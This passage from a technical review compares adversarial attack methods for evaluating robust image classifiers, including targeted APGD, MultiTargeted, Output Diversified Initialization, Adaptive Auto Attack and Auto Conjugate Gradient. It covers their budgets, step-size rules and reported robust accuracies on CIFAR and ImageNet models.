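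Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions of APGD and FAB after comparing them with the untargeted ones. Excluding MNIST, targeted APGD was stronger than untargeted APGD with the DLR loss on 35 of 36 models. Targeted FAB was stronger than untargeted FAB on 29 of 32. For the 24 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the median gap for APGD was 2.75 percentage points, or 275 images.

This figure overstates the benefit of targeting, because DLR is often not the best loss for an untargeted attack. Croce and Hein also ran untargeted APGD with the cross-entropy and margin losses. The table below compares targeted APGD with the best of the three untargeted attacks on each model.

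| Model | Untargeted, DLR loss | Untargeted, best loss | Targeted | Extra images broken by targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 46.03% | 44.56% | 44.28% | 28 of 10,000 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 54.04% | 53.9% | 53.10% | about 85 of 10,000 |
| 106-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 62.03% | 59.86% | 56.27% | 359 of 10,000 |
| More robust of two CIFAR-100 models | 31.66% | 30.4% | 28.48% | about 200 of 10,000 |
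| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.0% | 30.9% | 27.7% | 32 of 1,000 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.75% | 89.3% | 90.57% | about 120 fewer of 10,000 |

Using the best untargeted loss for each model reduces the median gap to targeted APGD on the 24 CIFAR-10 models from 2.75 points to about 1.8, but targeted APGD is still stronger on all 24.

### Whether the budgets match

The targeted APGD attack took 1.8 times as many steps as the untargeted one, because it had nine runs of 100 steps and the untargeted attack had five. Croce and Hein's results for untargeted APGD with cross-entropy suggest how much the extra runs matter. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, five runs broke between 19 and 31 more images than one run did, and going from five runs to nine should add even fewer. On the model from Mądry and colleagues, targeting broke 28 more images than the best untargeted attack, which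 extra runs might explain, but on each of the other nine models it broke at least 94 more.

Untargeted FAB, by contrast, uses more gradients than targeted FAB. At every step, it computes a gradient for each class to estimate which class's boundary is closest. With ten classes and five restarts, that makes about 5,000 gradients per image, while targeted FAB computes 900. Targeted FAB was still usually stronger, but the median gap on the 24 CIFAR-10 models was only 0.41 points, or 41 images. The gap may be small partly because untargeted FAB already chooses its class by estimated distance instead of by logit, which would leave less to gain from trying every class.

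*Mind the box* (2021), a later paper on attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one, compares untargeted APGD with cross-entropy and targeted APGD with the DLR loss, giving each five runs of 100 steps. On nine CIFAR-10 models, the targeted attack was stronger on five, by up to 2.2 points, weaker on three, by up to 1.4, and tied on one. This is much weaker support for targeting than the AutoAttack paper's result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting, because the two attacks also use different losses and five runs can cover only five of the nine wrong classes. The equal-budget experiments of Gowal and colleagues remain cleaner evidence.

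The largest gaps in the AutoAttack paper were on six of the 24 CIFAR-10 models, where targeting lowered accuracy by more than six points, and on three of those by more than eleven. Five of the six were defences whose published accuracy fell by 23 to 40 points under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so that ordinary gradient steps do little to help the attack. On these models, a targeted loss may help because it provides a usable gradient rather than because a different class is easier to reach.

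On MNIST, untargeted APGD with the DLR loss was stronger than the targeted version on six of nine models despite its smaller budget, and weaker on two. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did at least as well as every gradient-based component on all nine, so gradients seem to be unreliable for attacking these models, whichever class the attack targets.

### What the other components add

Targeted APGD accounts for nearly all of AutoAttack's successful attacks on robust CIFAR-10 models. On the ten most robust models, the full ensemble succeeded on between 1 and 24 more images than targeted APGD alone. *MixedNUTS* (2024), a paper on combining classifiers, likewise found that FAB and Square Attack rarely succeeded on its base models where both APGD attacks had failed. The other components are more useful against defences with misleading gradients. In one such case, the ensemble lowered accuracy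 from 33.61% to 29.35%.

A short run targeting each wrong class also lowers accuracy almost as much as a very long search. MultiTargeted took up to 180,000 steps per image to bring the TRADES model's accuracy down to 53.07%. Targeted APGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs, brought it down to 53.10% with 900 steps, a difference of three images.

Evaluators who ran both kinds of attack found similarly small differences. When *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) added MultiTargeted to AutoAttack to test a defence on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points, or one or two images.

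*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), by much of the team that had introduced MultiTargeted a year earlier, compared AutoAttack with its own suite of attacks. The suite ran untargeted APGD with two losses and then MultiTargeted with 200-step runs. On each of five CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, it broke between one and six more images than AutoAttack. On two CIFAR-100 models, AutoAttack broke 64 and 82 more images than the suite, although it targets only nine of the 99 wrong classes. The suite and AutoAttack also differ in losses and step sizes, so it isn't clear why the ranking reversed.

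### How many classes to target

Nine runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9% of them on CIFAR-100 and less than 1% on ImageNet. The reason for stopping at nine is cost. Melamed and colleagues counted how many times each component has to run the network forward, to compute the logits, and backward, to compute a gradient. The counts are for one image that resists every attack:

| Component | Forward passes | Backward passes |
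|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| APGD, nine targets | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, nine targets | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |

Targeting all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet with APGD would take 199,800 passes per image instead of 1,800. If the attack failed on all 5,000 of RobustBench's ImageNet test images, the total would be about a billion passes.

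Most reachable classes are near the top of the list. Gao and colleagues measured how much is lost by targeting only the first few. They trained a small residual network on each of three datasets and attacked it with 20-step runs aimed at either three or nine classes. They also tried ranking the classes by their probabilities on an image already perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack, instead of on the original.

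| Dataset | Three classes, ranked on original image | Three classes, ranked on attacked image | Nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.23% | 47.92% | 47.81% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.92% | 23.57% | 23.51% |
| SVHN | 52.45% | 51.97% | 51.84% |

Targeting nine classes instead of three broke 42 more images on CIFAR-10 and 41 more on CIFAR-100. On SVHN the difference was 0.61 points, or about 160 of its 26,032 test images. Ranking the classes on the attacked image closed about three quarters or more of each gap while still targeting only three classes. Gao and colleagues call this improvement limited and recommend ranking on the original image, which requires no preliminary attack. The improvement is small in absolute terms, but it suggests that the three-class attack misses these images mostly because it targets the wrong classes. The original logits don't fully show which classes the attack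 can reach once the image starts to change.

A few targets may work so well on CIFAR-10 because robust models make predictable mistakes. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined the errors of 17 robust CIFAR-10 models under APGD and found that the models mainly confused classes in pairs. If most images of one class have a single likely wrong class, the first or second target will usually be that class.

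The number of useful targets also depends on the perturbation limit. On Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, targeting nine classes instead of three made the attack succeed on 3 more images at a limit of 4/255, 42 more at 8/255 and 95 more at 12/255. On a larger network, the gains were 1, 33 and 97 images. A larger limit presumably lets the attack reach more classes, including some that initially rank low.

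All these experiments used datasets with at most 100 classes, so they don't show what happens with 1,000. The best evidence on that comes from Melamed and colleagues' MALT attack, which picks its nine targets by estimated distance. In their tests on robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and several more, without using FAB, Square Attack or an untargeted run. It took about a fifth of the time on ImageNet. Nine well-chosen targets therefore seem to be enough for almost every image that any of these attacks can break. But nobody has attacked all 999 wrong classes on these ImageNet models, so there could still be errors that both rankings miss.

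## Tests of random starting directions in output space

MultiTargeted needs a list of wrong classes to target, and on a dataset with 1,000 classes the evaluator has to leave most of them out. In 2020, Tashiro and colleagues proposed an attack that needs no list. It pushes the logits in a random direction for two steps, then runs ordinary PGD from there. Each restart uses a new direction, so the restarts begin at points where the model's outputs already differ.

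### From random weights to a starting point

Output Diversified Sampling (ODS) gives each class a random weight between −1 and 1. The weights form a vector $w$, and the weighted sum of the logits, $w \cdot z(x) = \sum_i w_i z_i(x)$, is a single number whose gradient the attacker can compute. Following that gradient tends to raise the logits with large positive weights and lower those with large negative ones. The ODS direction is this gradient, scaled to length 1:

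$$v = \frac{\nabla_x \left( w \cdot z(x) \right)}{\left\| \nabla_x \left( w \cdot z(x) \right) \right\|_2}.$$

Output Diversified Initialization (ODI) uses ODS to start a white-box attack:

1. Draw a random point from the perturbation set and a random $w$.
2. Move every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $w \cdot z$, and return any value that has left the perturbation set to its edge.
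3. Repeat step 2 from the new point.
4. Run PGD with the margin loss from there.
5. If the run fails, go back to step 1.

The perturbation set is $2\epsilon$ wide, so two steps of $\epsilon$ can move a pixel value from one edge to the other. If the signs of the gradient stay the same for both steps, as they would in a linear model, every pixel value ends at an edge. The starting point then depends only on $w$, not on the random point from step 1.

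The dog and truck example shows the effect. Suppose the cat logit stays at 4, so that

$$z_{\mathrm{cat}} = 4, \qquad z_{\mathrm{dog}} = 3 + 0.8\,\delta, \qquad z_{\mathrm{truck}} = 1 - 3.3\,\delta.$$

The differences between the logits are the same as before. Truck beats cat at $\delta = -1$, and dog never does. Four choices of $w$ give these starting points:

| Weights (cat, dog, truck) | $w \cdot z$ | Starting point | Leading wrong class there | Result |
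|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.2, 0.7) | $1.3 - 2.47\,\delta$ | $\delta = -1$ | Truck | Error found |
| (0.3, 0.5, −0.4) | $2.3 + 1.72\,\delta$ | $\delta = 1$ | Dog | No error |
| (−1, 1, 0) | $-1 + 0.8\,\delta$ | $\delta = 1$ | Dog | No error |
| (−1, 0, 1) | $-3 - 3.3\,\delta$ | $\delta = -1$ | Truck | Error found |

In the last two rows, the weight is +1 for one wrong class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the other. The weighted sum is then the MultiTargeted loss, $z_t - z_y$, so MultiTargeted uses $C-1$ of the directions that ODS could draw. MultiTargeted also keeps its direction for the whole run, while ODI uses its direction for only two steps, after which PGD moves toward whichever wrong class has the highest logit.

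Here $w$ and $-w$ send the input to opposite ends and are equally likely, so half of all ODI restarts find the error, compared with about a quarter of restarts with uniform noise. Two restarts succeed 75% of the time with ODI, about 45% with noise, and every time with MultiTargeted.

An attacker who can't compute a model's gradients can compute ODS directions on a substitute model instead. In one ImageNet test, this cut the average number of queries from 909 to 242. *GuidedRay* (2026) also diversifies the starting directions of a targeted attack that uses only predicted labels.

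### How far apart the starting points are

To check that ODI spreads the outputs, Tashiro and colleagues trained a robust CIFAR-10 model and used each method to generate ten starting points for each of 100 test images. The average distance between the resulting logit vectors was 6.41 for ODI and 0.38 for uniform noise. Two steps of ordinary PGD from random points gave only 0.43, so ODI's spread comes from the random directions and not merely from taking two gradient steps.

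Tashiro and colleagues say noise has little effect because deep networks are nonlinear, so different inputs need not produce different outputs. But noise would have little effect even in a linear model. Suppose all $d$ pixel values affect a logit equally strongly. The effects of random noise mostly cancel, so noise typically changes the logit by only $1/\sqrt{3d}$ of the largest possible change, which occurs when all the effects add up. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is about 1%.

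Some of this distance doesn't help an attacker. If the weights in $w$ happen to be about equal, ODI raises every logit together, which changes the distance but not the ranking of the classes. If the true class has by far the largest weight, ODI moves to a point where the model is more confident of the right answer. Tashiro and colleagues also plotted the margin loss at 100 starting points for one image. The points from noise clustered around −1.0, and those from ODI were much more spread out, so some ODI runs start further from success than any noise run.

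### Results at equal numbers of steps

In the main comparison, both attacks used 20 restarts and the same number of steps per restart, counting ODI's two steps. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models came from Mądry's group, and the ImageNet model was the denoising network that Gowal and colleagues had also attacked. The table gives robust accuracy, averaged over three trials.

| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Steps per restart | Noise | ODI | Extra images broken by ODI |
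|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% | 10 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 161 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% | 12 of 1,000 |

The CIFAR-10 gain is far larger than the variation between trials, which was about two images. On MNIST, the variation was up to five images, so a gain of ten images is less certain.

Better starting points evidently helped the CIFAR-10 attack more than extra steps did. With ODI, the attack used 400 steps per image. Ordinary PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues, took 180,000 steps to lower the same model's accuracy to 44.51%, and it still left six more images correctly classified than ODI did.

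It is unclear why ODI helps so little on MNIST. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI helps more when a network contains more nonlinear transformations, but Gowal and colleagues found that MNIST models were further from linear within the perturbation set than CIFAR-10 models. Both can be true, since the first claim is about the network's layers and the second is about its behaviour near an image. Nobody has tested whether either property predicts the gain from ODI.

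Other researchers have also found that ODI outperforms noise as a starting point. *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that ODI raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 by 1.8% for PGD and by 2.2% for a PGD variant that averages several gradients. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*. They tested both kinds of start on 35 CIFAR-10 defences and 12 CIFAR-100 defences, with four restarts of 25 steps. ODI gave the lower robust accuracy on all 47. The median gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.79 percentage points, or 79 images.

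The gap was very large on a few defences. One CIFAR-10 model, trained with a method that penalises irregular outputs near the training images, kept 52.77% accuracy under PGD with noise and 19.73% under ODI. AutoAttack lowered it to 1.35%. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect that such models mask their gradients, meaning that gradients near an image give an attacker little useful guidance. ODI may help there simply because it moves the search elsewhere, regardless of which wrong class has the highest score.

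A weak starting method can also distort a ranking of defences. Tashiro and colleagues attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences with 20 restarts of each method. The defence that ranked third under noise, with 56.49% accuracy, ranked last under ODI, with 39.52%, and the top two swapped places. For all six, switching from noise to ODI lowered accuracy more than increasing noise restarts from one to 20 did.

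### The comparison with MultiTargeted

Tashiro and colleagues then tuned their attack to compete for the lowest accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group. The tuned version spends ten steps on ODI and 140 on PGD, with a step size that falls twice by a factor of ten. Twenty restarts, or 3,000 steps per image, lowered accuracy to 44.00%. They compared this with 44.03% for MultiTargeted at 1,000 steps and 180 restarts, and reported that ODI needed 50 times less computation. (The ratio of the step counts is 60.)

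The difference in accuracy amounts to three images, and the 44.03% is for the combined attack, PGD+MT. MultiTargeted alone reduced accuracy to 44.05%, so ODI beat it by five images.

The saving in computation is weak evidence about MultiTargeted's efficiency, since Gowal and colleagues found that its strength levels off as steps and restarts increase. With 900 steps, less than a third of the number ODI used, Croce and Hein's targeted APGD came within 28 images of ODI's result on this model.

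Tashiro and colleagues report a fairer test in an appendix. They replaced ODI's random weights with those of MultiTargeted for the initial steps and left the rest of the attack and its budget unchanged. The MultiTargeted directions lowered accuracy slightly more on all three datasets. Accuracy was 44.33% against 44.45% for random directions on CIFAR-10, 89.95% against 90.21% on MNIST, and 42.2% against 42.3% on ImageNet, where the gap is a single image.

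Tashiro and colleagues think MultiTargeted did better here because its initial steps already work as an attack. They also argue that its directions are less diverse because they always lead away from the true class. If so, less diverse starting points were at least as good for PGD, which is evidence against the idea that a wider spread of logits is better in itself.

Random directions had a clearer advantage in a different kind of attack, Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. On the ImageNet model, the average perturbation length was 1.32 with ODI, 1.58 with noise and 2.30 with MultiTargeted directions. On MNIST, the three lengths were nearly equal.

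Liu, Cheng and colleagues also compared ODI with MultiTargeted, giving each attack five restarts of 100 steps on four CIFAR-10 defences. ODI succeeded on between 46 and 77 more images against three of them, and on about 1,240 more against the fourth, which probably masks its gradients. But their version of MultiTargeted used only three target classes and kept each target for a whole run. Tashiro and colleagues had used the target only for the initial steps, then switched to the margin loss. The results are compatible if it is best to start the search towards a target and then let the leading wrong class change.

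### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS published the three reviews of the paper by Tashiro and colleagues. All three reviewers thought the white-box gains were small. One described them as consistent but often slight, and another called the improvement over MultiTargeted marginal.

The first reviewer objected that the submitted version didn't count ODI's steps, which gave its attack a slightly larger budget than PGD, and suspected that the gains might disappear with equal budgets. The final paper deducts ODI's two steps from the PGD run, and the gain on CIFAR-10 is still 161 images. The second reviewer asked whether two steps of ordinary PGD would spread the logits just as well. The final paper answers that question by reporting a distance of 0.43.

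The second reviewer also pointed out that ODI needs at least two restarts to do better than noise. Tashiro and colleagues agree that the first ODI restart is sometimes worse than noise, because a random direction may lead to a poor local maximum. They rely on further restarts to find a useful direction.

The third reviewer asked whether restarts are wasted when $w$ favours the true class, particularly when there are few classes. The final paper acknowledges that some directions are useless but doesn't measure how many. As a rough estimate, the true class has the largest weight in 10% of draws with ten classes and in half of draws with two.

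These bad draws quickly matter less as the number of restarts grows. Suppose an image can only be misclassified as a truck, and that ODI succeeds when the truck class has a larger weight than both the true class and the current leading wrong class. Each of the three is equally likely to have the largest weight, so one restart succeeds with probability 1/3. The chance of at least one success is 56% with two restarts, 87% with five and 99.97% with 20. Real networks won't follow this rule exactly, but it suggests why ODI can be unreliable with one restart and work well with 20.

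According to the meta-review, the paper by Tashiro and colleagues received mixed reviews at first, but the reviewers later reached a consensus to accept it. Two reviewers raised their scores to 7 after the authors responded.

### Which directions succeed

Liu, Cheng and colleagues then measured which random directions are useful. They ran ODI with 50 restarts on 11 CIFAR-10 defences and averaged the weights from the successful attacks. If the choice of direction made no difference, these averages would be close to zero.

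On most defences, the average weight was negative for the true class and positive for the class that the model finally predicted. For 12 defences, the paper's supplementary material groups the successful attacks by where the class they reached had ranked in the original image's logits. The table shows five of these defences, under the names that Liu, Cheng and colleagues use. The last three columns describe attacks that reached the second-ranked wrong class.

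| Defence | Top wrong class reached: weight on it | Second reached: weight on it | Second reached: weight on top wrong class | Second reached: weight on true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | +0.10 | +0.54 | −0.16 | 0.00 |
| HYDRA | +0.15 | +0.45 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Pre-training | +0.29 | +0.42 | −0.32 | −0.13 |
| Interpolation | +0.34 | +0.36 | −0.12 | +0.23 |
| Regularization | −0.09 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.15 |

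Nine of the 12 defences resemble the first three rows. Attacks that reached the top-ranked wrong class depended little on $w$, and the average weight on that class was between 0.01 and 0.29. Attacks that reached the second-ranked class had usually started in its direction, with an average weight on it between 0.40 and 0.54. (A random weight that is always positive averages 0.5.) In those attacks, the average weight on the top-ranked wrong class was negative on all nine defences, so the successful directions tended to lower that class's output.

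Because the weights were random, this pattern is good evidence that the starting direction influences which class an attack reaches. It's weaker evidence that directions in output space let attacks succeed on more images. If an attack can make the classifier label an image as either a dog or a truck, a direction that favours truck will often lead to the truck label, but the attack would have succeeded anyway.

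On both Interpolation and Regularization, successful directions raised the output for the true class. On Interpolation, they also raised the output for the class the attack reached. On Regularization, the model with 19.73% accuracy under ODI, they lowered it, so the attack first moved away from the error it eventually found. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect masked gradients in both cases. Their result also complicates the third reviewer's worry, because a $w$ that favours the true class is often useful on these models.

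### Adaptive Auto Attack

Since successful directions share a pattern within each defence, Liu, Cheng and colleagues built an attack that learns the pattern as it runs. The first restart of Adaptive Auto Attack (A³) uses ordinary ODI. The attack then adds up the weights from all successful images and keeps only the sign of each total. Later restarts choose their weights as follows:

- The true class gets a random weight between −0.5 and 0.1 if its total was negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it was positive.
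- One wrong class, picked at random, gets +0.8 or −0.8, according to the sign of its total.
- The remaining classes get random weights between −1 and 1, as in ODI.

On an ordinary defence, a typical direction therefore has a weight of about −0.2 on the true class and +0.8 on one wrong class. This is close to a MultiTargeted direction with random weights added for the other classes.

A³ also saves time by dropping difficult images. At each restart, it sorts the remaining images by margin loss and stops attacking those with the lowest values. The share it drops rises from zero to 97%, and it attacks the rest for longer.

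Liu, Cheng and colleagues compared A³ with AutoAttack on the 47 CIFAR defences. A³ lowered robust accuracy further on every defence, by an average of 0.1 percentage points, or about ten images. It used about a tenth of the forward passes and a fifth of the backward passes. On the TRADES model, robust accuracy was 53.08% under AutoAttack and 53.01% under A³. A³ also placed first among 1,681 teams in a 2021 white-box attack competition organised by Alibaba Group and Tsinghua University.

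The learned directions account for only part of this. On three defences that showed no signs of masked gradients, adding them to an ODI attack broke between 4 and 15 more images. When the attack also gave up on difficult images, it broke another 8 to 14. The reduction in forward passes is also partly due to the many queries that AutoAttack uses for Square Attack.

In a separate test, Liu, Cheng and colleagues compared directions alone, using five restarts of 30 steps. They tried learned directions, random directions and the opposites of the learned ones. The table gives robust accuracy on six of the 11 defences.

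| Defence | Learned | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 59.73% | 59.91% | 60.00% |
| Pre-training | 54.96% | 55.11% | 55.48% |
| Self-adaptive | 53.33% | 53.48% | 53.59% |
| Feature Scatter | 38.29% | 38.68% | 40.90% |
| Interpolation | 40.01% | 42.52% | 55.47% |
| Regularization | 7.75% | 9.99% | 24.82% |

Learned directions worked best and reversed ones worst on all 11 defences. The reversed directions are a control for spread, meaning how far apart the starting points are in logits. In a linear model, reversing $w$ reverses every pixel change and therefore every logit change, so the spread stays exactly the same. Robust models are only approximately linear, but the spread should be similar on those without masked gradients. If so, the difference in success comes from where the starting points lie rather than from their spread.

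That difference is small on the seven defences without signs of masked gradients, where learned directions broke 10 to 18 more images than random ones and 18 to 52 more than reversed ones. Switching from noise to random directions has a larger effect. On the Self-adaptive defence, with five restarts of 100 steps, accuracy was 54.29% under PGD started from noise and 53.49% under ODI, a difference of 80 images. Adding learned directions to ODI broke only 15 more.

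Even reversed directions were better than noise on this defence, leaving 53.59% accuracy with 30 PGD steps per restart, compared with 54.29% for noise with 100. A reversed direction lowers one wrong class and slightly favours the true class, but its other eight weights are random, so it can still raise a wrong class that isn't leading. Undirected diversity therefore seems to provide most of the benefit on ordinary defences. With several restarts, some random directions are likely to favour a reachable class, so a learned rule can add little.

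## Tests of conjugate gradient search

MultiTargeted and ODI both need restarts to reach different wrong classes. In 2022, Yamamura and colleagues proposed Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), an attack meant to reach them within a single run. ACG maximizes the same margin loss as APGD and sets its step size by the same rule, but it moves in a different direction.

The margin loss compares the true class with the wrong class that has the highest logit, so a run changes its target, for example from dog to truck, whenever a step gives a different wrong class the highest logit. Steps along the gradient seldom change the target, because they raise the current target's logit relative to the true class's as steeply as possible. A longer step, or a step in another direction, is more likely to change it.

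### APGD's update and step size

APGD takes an ordinary PGD step to a provisional point $u$, then mixes in part of the previous move:

$$u^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}(g^{(k)})\right),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right).$$

Here $g^{(k)}$ is the gradient of the loss at $x^{(k)}$, and $\eta^{(k)}$ is the current step size. The last term, the momentum, adds a quarter of the previous move to the next one. At a constant step size, momentum can shorten a pixel value's move but can't reverse it, because the gradient step has three times the weight.

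The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of the perturbation set. The attack then decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. With a budget of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint and has found no better point since.

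After halving its step size, the attack continues from the best point found so far. Croce and Hein designed this rule so that the attack explores the whole perturbation set with large steps, then refines its best result with small ones. The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so a 500-step run keeps its full step size for at least the first 110.

APGD was compared on 43 models with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. With the margin loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 37 models. The models' average robust accuracy was 49.46% under APGD and 50.42% under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest, so APGD's changes to PGD lowered it by about one percentage point.

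### The conjugate gradient step

The conjugate gradient method is an old technique for problems where plain gradient steps make slow progress. On a long, narrow ridge, for example, the gradient points mostly across the ridge, so gradient ascent zigzags and hardly advances along it. Yamamura and colleagues chose the method because it works well on such ill-conditioned problems, and they also hoped it would spread the search more widely.

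ACG starts in the direction of the gradient, $s^{(0)} = g^{(0)}$. Each later step goes as follows, where $\langle a, b \rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries:

1. Compute the gradient $g^{(k)}$ at the current point.
2. Subtract it from the previous gradient: $y^{(k-1)} = g^{(k-1)} - g^{(k)}$.
3. Compute the Hestenes–Stiefel coefficient, named after two mathematicians, which sets how much of the old direction to reuse:

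$$\beta^{(k)} = \frac{-\langle g^{(k)}, y^{(k-1)} \rangle}{\langle s^{(k-1)}, y^{(k-1)} \rangle}.$$

4. Add that much of the old direction to the gradient: $s^{(k)} = g^{(k)} + \beta^{(k)} s^{(k-1)}$.
5. Move every pixel value by $\eta^{(k)}$ according to the sign of its entry in $s^{(k)}$, and project the result back into the perturbation set:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)}\,\mathrm{sign}(s^{(k)})\right).$$

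At each checkpoint, ACG applies APGD's two conditions for halving the step size. If it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found so far and also restores the search direction that led there.

The coefficient makes $\langle s^{(k)}, y^{(k-1)} \rangle$ equal to zero. On a surface with constant curvature, moving along $s^{(k)}$ then leaves the slope along the previous step unchanged, so the search doesn't undo what that step achieved. (The 2024 paper by Yamamura and colleagues prints the coefficient with an extra minus sign, which would destroy this property.)

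An example with two pixel values shows what reusing the old direction does. Suppose the previous step raised both values by $\eta$, and the gradients came out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Quantity | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old direction, here equal to the old gradient | 2 | 1 |
| New gradient | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient difference $y$ | 3 | −1 |
| New direction, with $\beta = 1$ | 1 | 3 |
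| Move under plain PGD | $-\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| Move under APGD | $-0.5\,\eta$ | $+\eta$ |
| Move under ACG | $+\eta$ | $+\eta$ |

The gradient for pixel 1 has changed sign, so the last step moved that pixel's value past a peak. PGD moves back towards the peak, and APGD does the same but only half as far. ACG keeps going because the old direction contributes more to this pixel's update than the new gradient does. This brings ACG closer to any higher peak further on, perhaps one belonging to another wrong class, but wastes a step if there is none.

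The new direction is not guaranteed to lead uphill. The coefficient can be negative, which reverses the old direction, or so large that the new direction is almost a copy of the old one. The group's later attack, ReACG, rescales the coefficient for that reason. Using only signs also discards most of what the formula computed. In the example, the direction (1, 3) becomes (1, 1), which no longer satisfies the condition that the coefficient was meant to enforce. ACG therefore chooses directions as the conjugate gradient method does but lacks its mathematical guarantees. It can recover from bad steps because it keeps its best point and returns there whenever it halves the step size.

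The large initial step size increases the difference between ACG and APGD. A step of $2\epsilon$ followed by projection moves each pixel value to one edge of its allowed range. Until ACG first halves the step size, it therefore moves between corners of the perturbation set, and a pixel value crosses its whole range whenever its search direction reverses. APGD averages successive moves, so a value that has stayed at the upper edge moves only three quarters of the way to the lower edge when its gradient changes sign.

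### The comparison on 64 models

Yamamura and colleagues ran both attacks on 64 models from RobustBench, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They used the margin loss and ran each attack either once or five times. The table shows how often each of the four options had the highest or second-highest success rate.

| Attack | Highest success rate | Second-highest |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, one run | 0 models | 1 model |
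| APGD, five runs | 1 | 14 |
| ACG, one run | 0 | 49 |
| ACG, five runs | 63 | 0 |

With five runs each, ACG did better than APGD on 63 of the 64 models. A single ACG run, which involves no random choices, did better than five APGD runs on 49 models (77%). On the one model where ACG lost, the second-place counts imply that even a single APGD run beat five ACG runs.

The typical gain was about half a percentage point, or 50 images in a test set of 10,000. That is roughly half of what Croce and Hein gained by moving from PGD to APGD. The one outlier was a CIFAR-10 model by Ding and colleagues, on which the success rate rose from 49.67% under APGD to 55.77% under ACG, a difference of 610 images.

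ACG's overall advantage over untargeted APGD is unlikely to be due to chance because it appears across so many models, even though many of them have similar architectures and training. An evaluator who switched from untargeted APGD to ACG would usually get a slightly lower estimate of robust accuracy, and only rarely a very different one.

ACG achieves this gain with almost no extra computation per step. At each step, both attacks need one forward and one backward pass through the network, which take up nearly all the computing time. ACG's coefficient requires two more sums of products over the pixel values, or about 6,000 multiplications for a CIFAR-10 image, while a single pass through a large wide residual network takes billions. On an image that resists every attempt, one ACG run uses a fifth as many passes as five APGD runs, so the result on 49 models matters to anyone with many models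 to test.

### Long runs and restarts

Yamamura and colleagues also found that one run of 500 steps did about as well as five runs of 100. This would make sense if a single run already explores as widely as several runs from random starting points, leaving little for restarts to add.

The step-size rule could also explain this result. A run of 500 steps keeps its largest step size for at least 110 steps, while each run of 100 may halve it after 22. Croce and Hein observed that APGD's loss also rises more slowly with a larger budget but ends higher, because the attack explores for longer. A long run could therefore match several short ones even if the conjugate gradient direction contributed nothing.

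Restarts still help ACG. In their 2024 paper, Yamamura and colleagues drew starting points at random from the perturbation set and found that robust accuracy kept falling as they added runs. In the 64-model comparison, five ACG runs also did better than one on all 63 models where ACG won. A single run evidently misses some regions where a restart might find an error.

### A second test on newer models

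The 2024 paper compared APGD and ACG again on 30 models, which included the ten highest-ranked on each of the three RobustBench leaderboards in October 2023. Each attack ran once for 100 steps, starting from the original image. The gains in the table are the percentage-point reductions in robust accuracy from replacing APGD with ACG.

| Dataset | Margin loss: ACG better | Margin loss: median gain | DLR loss: ACG better | DLR loss: median gain |
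|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 of 10 models | 0.26 | 9 of 10 models | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 of 10 | 0.36 | 9 of 10 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet | 10 of 10 | 0.58 | 10 of 10 | 1.03 |

ACG kept its advantage over APGD on stronger defences and with a second loss, DLR. With DLR, its advantage on ImageNet nearly doubled, mostly because APGD did worse. Switching from the margin loss to DLR raised robust accuracy under APGD by 0.24 to 0.62 points on all ten ImageNet models, while robust accuracy under ACG changed by at most 0.26 points in either direction. ACG seems less sensitive to the choice between these losses, which is useful to an evaluator who doesn't know in advance which will work better.

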